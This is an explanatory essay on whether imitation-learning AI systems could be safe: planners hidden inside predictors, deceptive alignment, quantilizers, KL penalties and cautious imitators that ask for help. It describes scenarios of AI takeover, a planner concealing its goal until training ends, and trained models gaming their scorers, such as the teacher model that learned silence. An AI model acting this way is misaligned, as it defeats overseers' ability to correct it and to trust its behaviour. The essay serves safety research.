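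Ordinary inaccuracy makes an imitator unreliable, which could be disastrous if it controlled something where a single mistake kills people. But a takeover would require errors that all push in the same direction, as they might if the imitator contained a planner with its own goal. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe how that could happen.

### A planner inside the predictor

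Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. A program predicting an expert's verdict on a stamp, for example, might do better to spend its time on the perforations than on the colour. Some part of the program has to make these decisions, and that part's goal is to predict accurately. Almost any goal is easier to reach with control over humanity and all its computers, so this part will try to get that control.

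Cohen and Hutter reply that the decision-making part would first have to learn that its decisions can affect the outside world. So far, their only visible effect has been to change a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. A simple model that covers only the calculation accounts for this. So does a much more complicated model, in which the calculation runs on a computer on Earth and might affect other things through a hardware flaw. Since both fit past experience, the decision-making part should settle on the simple one and never try to affect anything outside the calculation. It may learn a lot about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But a model that predicts what happens on Earth needs extra machinery to work out what would happen if the decision-making part made a different decision.

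The extra machinery might add little complexity to a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about how language models work. Even so, the complicated model wouldn't improve any predictions unless the program could already influence the world, so training puts little pressure on the program to adopt it.

Yudkowsky also argued, in 2023, that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be capable of such reasoning itself, and that this reasoning could lead it to conclude that controlling people is the best way to reach most goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator needs only the human kind of reasoning, which is rather lazy, and that a plan has no effect unless something carries it out. Suppose an imitator of a stamp collector contains a routine that works out which emails and bank transfers would secure a set of stamps. The routine's output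 is a list in the computer's memory. The imitator uses the list to predict what the collector will type, then types it. It therefore carries out only the plans it expects the collector to carry out, so its safety again depends on whether it predicts the collector accurately.

Deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a network contains one part that predicts the collector and another that plans for a different goal. Training will change the planner if the network predicts badly. The planner takes this into account, so it leaves the correct predictions alone until training ends and then starts to interfere with them. Until then the network has the same log loss as one without a planner, and no test on the recordings would expose it.

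Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper all involve reinforcement learning. They doubt that a planner inside an imitator would come to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment to the network, or that the adjusted network would still be itself, because neither belief helps to predict a collector. They also argue that the planner couldn't protect itself. Its only useful job during training is to approve the other part's predictions every time, and "a rock could do that". The network would predict better if training used the planner's parameters for something else, such as recognising exceptions. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve a prediction or spoil it, and spoiling it would lead to further changes.

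Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the planner and the predictor share all their parameters, training can't simply reuse the planner's. They still expect the planner to degrade, just as a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music will gradually lose its ability to recognise music if engineers keep training it only on pictures.

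Cohen had discussed this in *Just Imitate Humans?* with another participant, who thought training would make such a planner cleverer without changing its goal, because a planner that always cooperates behaves the same way whatever its goal is. Cohen expected the planner to have trouble preserving any inclination to turn on people, since each adjustment makes cooperation a little more likely. That is true if the planner sometimes fails to cooperate during training, but otherwise the adjustments have nothing to correct, and only the competition for parameters works against the inclination.

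### Broadcasts from another universe, and characters in a story

Christiano's 2016 objection is easiest to follow for an ideal predictor that considers every program that might explain its data. One of these programs might simulate a universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours. Suspecting that someone is running such a predictor, they broadcast a record of human behaviour that matches the real one up to a well-chosen moment, then diverges from it. A predictor that gave this program enough weight would output whatever served their interests, such as instructions for building an AI that works for them. Christiano considers this possible but not necessarily likely.

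The inhabitants would have to pick our world out of all the worlds that are important and open to influence. Cohen and Hutter compare the program containing the inhabitants with one that picks from the same set of worlds without them. The second program fits the record equally well, and they argue that it is much shorter. If it is 100 bits shorter, the program with the inhabitants starts at a disadvantage of about 10^30 to 1, and no observation before the betrayal would reduce that.

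The argument depends on whether leaving out the inhabitants makes the program shorter. Defining an "important" world might take a lot of code, and it could conceivably take less to specify a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves and works out the definition. Cohen and Hutter doubt this, because the inhabitants would also have to be willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they could never check. They add that if the explanation with the inhabitants were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

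Gwern Branwen, a writer, raised a more down-to-earth possibility in 2022. An AI trained on human text might treat its own recent actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories often end with the AI taking over the world, so it would continue the story by trying to do the same. Branwen thinks this is plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter expect this to happen only if someone deliberately starts such a story, since the training record comes from people going about their lives. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write. An author can describe a takeover in general terms but can't write a plan that would work, so connecting the author's keyboard to the internet wouldn't put anyone in danger. This argument seems right about taking over the world, but it is less reassuring about smaller crimes, because plenty of authors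 could write a convincing fraudulent email for a character to send.

### Is unlimited planning simpler than human planning?

To imitate a collector who plans, a system has to do some planning itself. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that training is unlikely to reproduce human planning exactly, and that a close but inexact copy could be dangerous. People plan only so far ahead, and they eventually have enough of what they want. A network might learn to plan as they do but without these limits. Its copy of a collector who thinks three moves ahead and is content with 2,000 stamps would then be something like Hay's device.

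Krueger was unsure how much this matters. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and engineers could choose types of model that can't easily plan.

Cohen and Hutter present the argument as a claim that "collect stamps as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "collect stamps as a person would", so an imitator may explain some of the recorded actions as perfect planning and then plan perfectly in similar situations. They reply that a predictor has to explain the whole record, and a model in which people usually act like people but plan perfectly in a few special situations is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. People also couldn't assemble a record that contained only perfect planning, because they can't recognise it. No one has ever planned perfectly, if that includes seizing the world to make sure of the stamps.

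Suppose leaving out the human limits makes a planner ten bits shorter to describe. An ideal predictor would initially give the unlimited planner odds of 1,024 to 1. The collector then does something that a limited planner would do 70% of the time and an unlimited one 1%, such as leaving a fair early because it is raining. This multiplies the odds in favour of the limited planner by 70. After two such actions, the limited planner is ahead by nearly five to one, and after ten, by about 3 × 10^15 to one.

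Cohen made essentially this point to Krueger in 2019. Cohen first thought the worry was about human-like planning for a slightly inhuman goal, which didn't sound catastrophic. Krueger explained that it was about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler. Cohen replied that a person who was a superb planner, whatever their goal, would have tried something like taking over the world. The record contains no such attempt, so it rules out every hypothesis that the person is a superb planner, regardless of the goal. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but had not decided how conclusive it was.

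The evidence is less conclusive if the record is narrow. A superb planner in the collector's place might not try to take over the world, because nobody can do that from a stamp fair. It would still seem odd in everyday life, because it would never spend an evening admiring stamps it already owned unless this led to more of them, so recordings of ordinary life would count heavily against it. But if the record contains only auctions that finish within three moves, a planner that looks three moves ahead and one that looks 300 moves ahead may make identical bids. The simpler planner would then keep its lead of 1,024 to 1 until the imitator faced a longer problem.

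Krueger's other doubt was about neural networks, which don't weigh every hypothesis from the start. Krueger pictured a network having a series of "aha" moments, each time finding a general explanation and memorising whatever it doesn't cover. The network might discover planning in one of these moments and only later learn that people plan with shortcuts and restrictions, and Krueger called the time in between "a dangerous window".

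The chess results in the previous section make such a stage plausible. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best at predicting even weak players' moves, so a system that knows little about people may improve its predictions by planning better than they do. The same results suggest the stage can end, since ordinary search made Maia worse at predicting people.

A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that training might take a network the other way. A network that contains a rough planner can improve its predictions by making the planner's goals more human, or by becoming clever enough to work out what a human would do, whatever its own goals are. The participant thought the second was more likely, and that the network would end up with strange goals and better reasoning than people have. Cohen accepted that larger versions of current methods might produce planners with their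 own goals, but was fairly optimistic that engineers could eliminate them by favouring networks that need little time or memory. Cohen also cited a proof that a predictor that always uses the most probable hypothesis eventually gets arbitrarily close to the truth, provided the truth is among its hypotheses. However, the proof is about where training ends up, and Krueger's window comes before that.

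How much harm a network could do during such a stage depends on what it controls. In ordinary behaviour cloning it controls nothing during training, because it only assigns probabilities to recorded actions, and engineers can finish training before they let it act. DAgger is riskier because it lets half-trained imitators act. Engineers might also stop training too early, and they could not tell from the average loss that the network was still in this stage.

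Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, consider a similar question about a different design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They ask whether training could pass through dangerous predictors on the way to an accurate one. They group the predictors that training might produce by loss, and argue that dangerous ones are rare in every group because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. They prove that, at any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

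They don't measure either number. They expect C to be small because nothing in their training method rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The same is true of behaviour cloning from a fixed record. But Krueger's argument suggests how C might be large anyway, because planning lowers the loss and unlimited planning may be the easiest kind to find.

Bengio and colleagues also avoid building an imitator, partly because they think a system trained to imitate human text may well pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Their system instead learns from statements such as "this author wrote this sentence" and estimates whether the sentence is true.

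### An imitator that asks for help

A builder can make an imitator ask for help whenever it might not be accurate enough, rather than argue that it probably will be. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian imitator that does this.

The imitator keeps a list of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator. A hypothesis stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every heavier hypothesis, so a smaller α gives a longer and more cautious list. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list gives it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to hand the decision to the demonstrator. Here is how it would act with two hypotheses about the stamp collector:

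| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy online | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Visit a fair | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Trade with a friend | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Let the collector decide | – | – | 0.14 |

Under this rule, the imitator won't take an action on its own if any hypothesis on the list gives it zero probability. Suppose Krueger's unlimited planner is on the list and assigns a probability of 0.99 to releasing a virus, while an accurate hypothesis assigns zero. The imitator will never release the virus on its own. It will almost always ask the collector, who does something else, and the unlimited planner then loses nearly all its weight. The same goes for a hypothesis about broadcasts from another universe.

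If the true hypothesis is on the list, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator decides when the imitator asks, and including those decisions makes an action more likely by a factor of at most one plus the probability of asking. If hypothesis A is true, for example, a visit to a fair has a probability of 0.285 instead of 0.25, or 14% higher. If an imitator asked with a probability of 1% at each step, any outcome of a hundred choices would be at most 2.7 times as likely as if the demonstrator had made them all.

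Most of the proofs concern how often the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues show that if you cube the probability of asking at each choice and add up the results over all time, the total has a finite expected value. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, but may never stop. For example, the probability could be one over the square root of the number of choices so far, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million choices. The true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, this lower bound is 99%.

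The main theorem combines these results to limit the probability of any bad event over a given number of steps while the imitator is running, provided that the true hypothesis stays on the list. The limit is lower if the event would have been less likely with the demonstrator in charge. Unlike the guarantees for DAgger, the theorem doesn't require a cap on how bad the event can be or a world that restarts after each attempt, which matters for a collector with a single bank account.

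The limit is much less impressive in actual numbers. With ten possible actions, a hundred choices, and the values of w and α above, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in 10^58,000,000 runs. The veto rule alone gives a much better limit for such a short run. An action can at most double in probability at each step, so an event can become at most 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Neither limit is useful if people release a virus once in a million choices.

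The imitator may do far better than the theorems guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested it on their travel agent with three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of those steps, so the agent made only about 4% of the recommendations. No client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem would allow the sum of cubed probabilities to reach about 2 × 10^50, but in these runs it can't have been much above 487.

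Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are the assumptions. The true description of the demonstrator has to be among the hypotheses, which they admit is unrealistic in many settings. They think a close approximation might be enough if it also rarely causes bad events, but they haven't proved it. The builder also has to set α well below w without knowing w. If weights depend on program length, a person who takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of about 10^−301, and a real person would surely take far more. Recording the person for a while first can raise this weight greatly, but only if most of the wrong hypotheses make different predictions from the true one during the recording.

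A builder can use the idea without the proofs by training several networks and having the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention an experiment by another team in which this made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, and the system won't ask for help when they agree.

### What could a perfect copy do?

Even an exact copy of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the same situation, and the copy will face situations that no person has faced. One commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?* observed that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others, but often not when they have a lot, and expected a group of powerful imitators to become a clique hostile to real people.

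Readers of Cohen and Hutter's paper have also argued online about why nobody has ever taken control of humanity. One thought it was because nobody could, and guessed that at least one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without other people's consent if given the chance. Another replied that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. Both agreed that very few people would want humanity to die out. So Cohen and Hutter's argument that a perfect imitator would not cause extinction seems sound, but their argument that it would not take control depends partly on it having no more power than people have had so far.

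Running many fast copies of a system that imitates people could make rare human behaviour much more likely to occur in a given year. Suppose an ordinary person does something terrible once in a million years of work. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed do 100,000 years of work in a year, so the chance that at least one does something terrible that year is about 10%.

Copies of one person may also fail together. If 1% of people would obey a criminal order, a manager who gives it to 1,000 employees can expect about ten to obey, and the other 990 might report it. If the employees are all copies of one person, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 obey. Copying many different people would reduce this problem.

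It is also impossible to record how people behave when they can duplicate themselves, think faster by buying hardware, or, as another commenter put it, can't get a hug. The imitator has to extrapolate from ordinary life, and no one can check the result against real human behaviour. Wei Dai asked whether imitators that managed other imitators might develop ambitions to remake the world. Cohen considered such worries minor compared with the usual fears about AI, and didn't think everyone would die if the demonstrators were well-adjusted people, however strange things became for their copies.

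Cohen also thought the real people could stay in charge, because they would control everything the copies saw, could watch them constantly, and could reward them at almost no cost. Cohen called this "a dictator's dream", and thought keeping order among seven billion copies would be more like governing a large population than controlling an alien mind. Wei Dai answered that nobody has found a very robust way to govern a large population either, that the attempt might start a war, and that so much power could corrupt the people who held it. Cohen also raised the moral problem that the copies might experience being prisoners, but thought careful design of the training data could avoid this.

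A perfect copy of a person may be safe but too weak to protect anyone from more dangerous systems. Cohen wanted to use copies to stop others from building a maximiser. Cohen was sure that seven billion would be enough, because one could watch each person, and thought 1,000 might do, or even ten if they could earn enough to pay for rapidly growing numbers of new copies. Cohen roughly estimated that a team with ten times its rival's computing power could have only about ten copies working when the rival's maximiser was ready, though it could run more once training no longer took up most of its computers. Copies that can't keep learning as people do would be at a further disadvantage.

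Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict competing AI systems that plan over the long term, without placing the same burdens on imitators. Regulators would then have to tell the two apart, which could be hard because a company can train a system purely by imitation and later add a reward, or have another program pick the best of the actions the imitator suggests.

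## What if the system picks the best of the imitated actions?

Suppose a company has a good imitator of stamp collectors but wants more stamps than the average collector gets. It could generate a hundred plans with the imitator, estimate how many stamps each would bring in, and carry out the best one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does roughly this. Taylor's guarantee limits how much more harm this can do than plain imitation. But the guarantee covers selection from the trusted distribution itself, and the company has only a learned approximation of it.

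### Why harm grows by at most 1/q

A quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions until their base probabilities add up to q, then divides each of those probabilities by q so that they add up to one. When q is 0.01, an action with a base probability of 0.002 gets a probability of 0.2 if it is kept and zero otherwise. An action on the borderline gets the remaining probability, which is never more than its base probability divided by q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

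The limit on harm follows in one line. If D(a) is the base probability of an action, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and h(a) the harm it does, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

If collectors do £3 of damage per plan on average, a quantilizer does at most £30 on average when q is 0.1, and at most £300 when q is 0.01. These limits hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score.

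The inequality fails if harm can be negative. Suppose half of all plans do £100 of damage and the other half do £100 of good that the score ignores. The average harm is zero, so the inequality would limit the expected harm from a quantilizer with q at one half to twice zero, which is still zero. But if the damaging plans bring in more stamps, the quantilizer does £100 of damage every time.

The factor also multiplies when the system selects repeatedly. If it chooses each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.1, the whole sequence can become 10^20 times as likely. Selecting once among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but the base distribution then has to cover complete plans.

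Picking the best of N samples has a similar limit. An action can be picked only if it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability of appearing in a single sample.

### When the distribution is learned

Suppose people release a virus once in a million decisions, and training makes the imitator's probability of doing so 0.001 higher than theirs, with the extra probability taken evenly from all other actions. The table shows the chance of releasing a virus per decision.

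| System | Choosing from the true human distribution | Choosing from the learned one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitator | 0.000001 | about 0.001 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | at most 0.0001 | at most about 0.1 |

The error raises the stamp collectors' average log loss only from 0.746 to 0.747. The imitator gives every ordinary action 99.9% of the probability it should have, and minus the logarithm of 0.999 is 0.001.

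In this case the quantilizer does reach its limit. The virus is expected to yield far more stamps than any honest plan, so the quantilizer keeps it. The imitator gives the virus a probability of 0.001, and the quantilizer keeps only the top 0.01 of the imitator's probability, so the virus makes up a tenth of what remains. In a thousand decisions, the imitator would release about one virus and the quantilizer about a hundred.

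Plain imitation isn't safe here either, since its risk has also risen a thousandfold. Selection changes which errors matter. If the stray probability had been on a plan that brings in no stamps, the quantilizer would have discarded that plan. It multiplies the probability only of errors that score well, but terrible plans can score very well, as in Hay's story.

### Carey's three games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the score measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, a simulated robot was supposed to travel forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the designer wanted a high score without the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers and letting it bounce there indefinitely.

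Carey ranked recordings of human play by score and trained networks, called quantilizers, to imitate only the best fraction q. Three other programs learned to maximise the score by reinforcement learning, and all of them exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these maximisers in every game, judged by what the designer wanted.

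The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. It did outperform the maximisers, but it outperformed imitation in only one game.

The theory would have predicted the best result in pinball, the only game where the ignored part of the designer's aim could make things worse but never better. Scarce data may partly explain why that didn't happen. With q at 0.01, a builder keeps about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings but only about four of the 380 pinball recordings.

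Carey's theorems also show when selection is worth the risk. If the demonstrators' plans cost an average of £2 in ways the score ignores, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could cost £20. Its guarantee is better than the imitator's only if selection raises the expected score by more than £18. If the ignored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

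### How much does selection gain?

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that selection gains little for the computing power it uses. The natural way to build a quantilizer is to ask a language model for the plan of a good person who wants to do the task, repeat this 1/q times, and keep the best plan. A hundred samples provide less than seven bits of selection, because seven yes-or-no choices can single out one item in 128. A thousand samples provide only about ten bits. Jermyn suspects it would be better to use the computing power on a larger model with more training.

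If the plans' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 200 stamps and a standard deviation of 50, the top 1% of plans bring in 333 stamps on average, and the top 0.01% bring in 398. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.01% therefore gets about 20% more stamps than one that picks from the top 1%, but it takes a hundred times as many samples and its limit on harm is a hundred times as high.

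Jermyn also expects the system to become both more capable and more dangerous as it draws more samples. A single sample is about as safe as the person it imitates, but is very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. With many samples, the model might produce the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or that of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist, since its training data includes stories about such AIs.

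One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without a human distribution, not to make imitators safer. The stamp example supports this: Hay's device is certain to release the virus, while a quantilizer with q at 0.01 and an accurate base distribution does so at most once in 10,000 decisions. The same reader thought the extra computation might be avoidable, for example by training a second model on the selected plans, but saw a more important weakness in that the training distribution itself may not be safe. Jermyn also doubted that anyone could put a useful limit on the hidden harm of an action, which the guarantee requires.

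### A penalty instead of a cut-off

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. They train the model to maximise its expected score minus a constant γ times its KL divergence from the base model, with the sum in the divergence weighted by the trained model's probabilities. The optimal model gives each action its base probability multiplied by e^(score/γ), rescaled so that the probabilities total one.

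A system that picks the best of the imitated actions can look much like a quantilizer when those actions are common. Suppose a trip to the fair scores 2 points, buying online scores 1 and trading with a friend scores 0.

| Action | Human distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | KL penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy online | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Visit a fair | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Trade with a friend | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

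The quantilizer and the penalised system differ in how they treat rare actions with high scores. If releasing a virus has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 20, the quantilizer does it at most twice in a million decisions. The penalised system multiplies the base probability by e^20, or about 485 million, before rescaling, and so releases the virus 99% of the time. Limiting the score to 2 points would prevent this, because no action's probability could then rise by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4.

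Taylor placed the two methods in one family, based on a measure called the Rényi divergence. For a system P and a base distribution Q, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln(the average under P of (P/Q)^(α − 1))

The larger α is, the more the measure depends on the actions whose probability has risen most. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes the KL divergence, an average of the logarithms of the ratios P/Q. As α goes to infinity, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the best system under that penalty is a quantilizer. Values of α in between give designs between the KL-penalised system and the quantilizer.

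A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts only the average of the log of how much more likely the system makes each action, while a quantilizer caps the increase for every action. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 never has a KL divergence above ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a system limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could release the one-in-a-million virus about 38% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer.

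*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the scorer is wrong about rare outputs. The base model produces a bad output once in a thousand tries. People would rate it one point below a good one, but the scorer rates it one point above. The scorer looks accurate on the base model's outputs, with an average error of 0.002. With γ at 0.1, however, 96% of the trained system's outputs are bad.

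Checking more ordinary outputs is an inefficient remedy. If there are 100 different bad outputs and each human label corrects the score of only one, there is a 95% probability that after 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs, the bad ones would still make up at least 72% of what the trained system produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that about 1,500 labels would be enough if the developer instead labelled outputs that the trained system might come to favour. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, checking such outputs reduced exploitation of the scorer, while checking ordinary ones did not.

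### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when the scorer is imperfect and the base model is an imitation. The developer wants the trained system to stay close to a trusted person but can only keep it close to an imitator of that person. Even if the imitator is close to the person, the system may not be, because closeness is measured by KL divergence, which lacks a rule that ordinary distances follow: if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other.

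Suppose a collector never releases viruses, an imitator releases one with probability 0.001, and a trained system behaves exactly like the imitator. The trained system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the collector's divergence from the imitator is 0.001. But the trained system's divergence from the collector is infinite, because it sometimes releases a virus and the collector never does. Training an imitator on log loss only makes the collector's divergence from the imitator small.

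Other measures aren't necessarily better than KL divergence. Total variation distance obeys the ordinary rule for distances, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a system limited by it adds probability only to the actions with the highest expected score. If the limit lets the system move 0.01 of its probability, it can put all 0.01 on releasing the virus, even when the base distribution perfectly copies a person who would never release one. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the system from taking actions that have zero probability under the base distribution.

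But a careful imitator treats very little as impossible. The ideal Bayesian imitator, for example, gives more weight to shorter programs, but for each program that describes the collector, there is a slightly longer one that behaves like the collector until some event happens, then does whatever maximises the score. If the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so no recording can favour the first. The previous section's argument that everyday behaviour would expose a superb planner doesn't help, because this planner behaves exactly like the collector until the event.

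If the addition takes 40 bits, these modified programs keep at least 2^−40 of the total weight, or about one part in a trillion. Such a small weight is harmless in an imitator that picks its actions at random, but a system trained to maximise a score can look for this possibility and act on it.

Theorem 1 shows that for any score, any event that has not happened before, and any target below the best achievable value, there is a policy that beats the target after the event and stays close to the imitator. Its KL divergence, in bits, is less than the sum of four program lengths: a small constant for the search routine, and the lengths needed to describe the score, the event, and a number that combines the target with the probability of the history so far. This bound does not grow with the number of actions, so if the sum were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the average over a million actions would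 be less than 0.001 nats per action. The system could also imitate the collector perfectly until the event, leaving its whole KL allowance for afterwards.

More recordings hardly help. As they accumulate, they come to include the simplest events, so the system has to wait for an event that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event not yet recorded eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The bound doesn't otherwise depend on the size of the training record.

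The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that it would be harmful, because nearly maximal reward often requires something like seizing control of the reward.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, which also played the student. After each of the student's replies, a second program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

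The usual penalty per token was hard to adjust. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers therefore capped the teacher's KL divergence over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

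The teachers learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher with a 20-nat allowance also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of that allowance in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, the base model predicts more silence.

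Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of conversations and pick the better teacher. It picked the base model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length without raising the limit on total divergence, the 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teachers more often, even though the divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

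With an allowance of 10 nats, the trained model can always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher is further from real people than from the base model. This inference rests on a judgment about the training text rather than a measurement, and internet text may contain more broken transcripts than one would expect.

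The experiment supports the theory's claim that a system can redirect an imitator to simple, unlikely behaviour with a small one-off penalty. It doesn't test the claim that maximising the score is what makes behaviour simple, because silence would be simple whatever the score was.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A system then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. The same replacement would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, because 1/q times the imitator's probability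 for an action is at most 1/q times the person's.

If no action fits within the system's limit, it has to ask for help. A greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained networks might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic.

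*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that engineers can run. The program draws an answer from one of several models at random, then accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models give that answer. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. The user chooses s and doesn't need to know which models are safe.

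Suppose three imitators each give a different harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, and give the other two harmful actions one in a million. With s at 2 and R at 10, the chance of any one of those actions is at most one in 100,000. If all three imitators give one in a thousand to the same action, the limit rises to one in a hundred, which is worse than the one in a thousand from a single imitator. This is a serious worry if Cohen and colleagues are right that careful imitators all give some probability to the same simple behaviours. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may agree so rarely that the program often gives no answer.

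Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the imitator and make the maximiser itself avoid untried strategies. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. Once it is getting high rewards, it expects that a new strategy could gain it little and might lose it a lot. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 1,000, an agent that otherwise expects 0.9 would hand over control if it saw about a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 permanently. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that it never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. But their agent is based on AIXI, so nobody can run it exactly.

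### Do trained networks behave this way?

No trained network weighs every possible program, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks. Cohen and colleagues answer that if extremely careful reasoning leads to this problem, more careful networks may come closer to having it. Ebtekar and Cohen cite several studies in which large networks also favour simple explanations. A network could also have the same weakness simply because a language model normally gives every token at least a little probability, whatever its training data contained.

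This may affect fewer current models than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They describe all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave it out, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The theorem gives no reassurance about these models, because without the penalty nothing in their objective keeps them near human behaviour.

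Selection can go wrong even when the base model is reasonably good. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a scorer to pick one. On school mathematics, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers increased, then fell to 71.5%. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it peaked at 17.3%, then fell to 1.7%. The limit of N times the base rate doesn't prevent this, because wrong answers were already common.

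Yu and colleagues then lowered the scores of answers that looked unlike the model's typical ones. Accuracy on school mathematics with 512 answers rose to 81.1%. On the harder problems, ignoring the scorer and picking the most typical answer worked best, with 22.1% accuracy.

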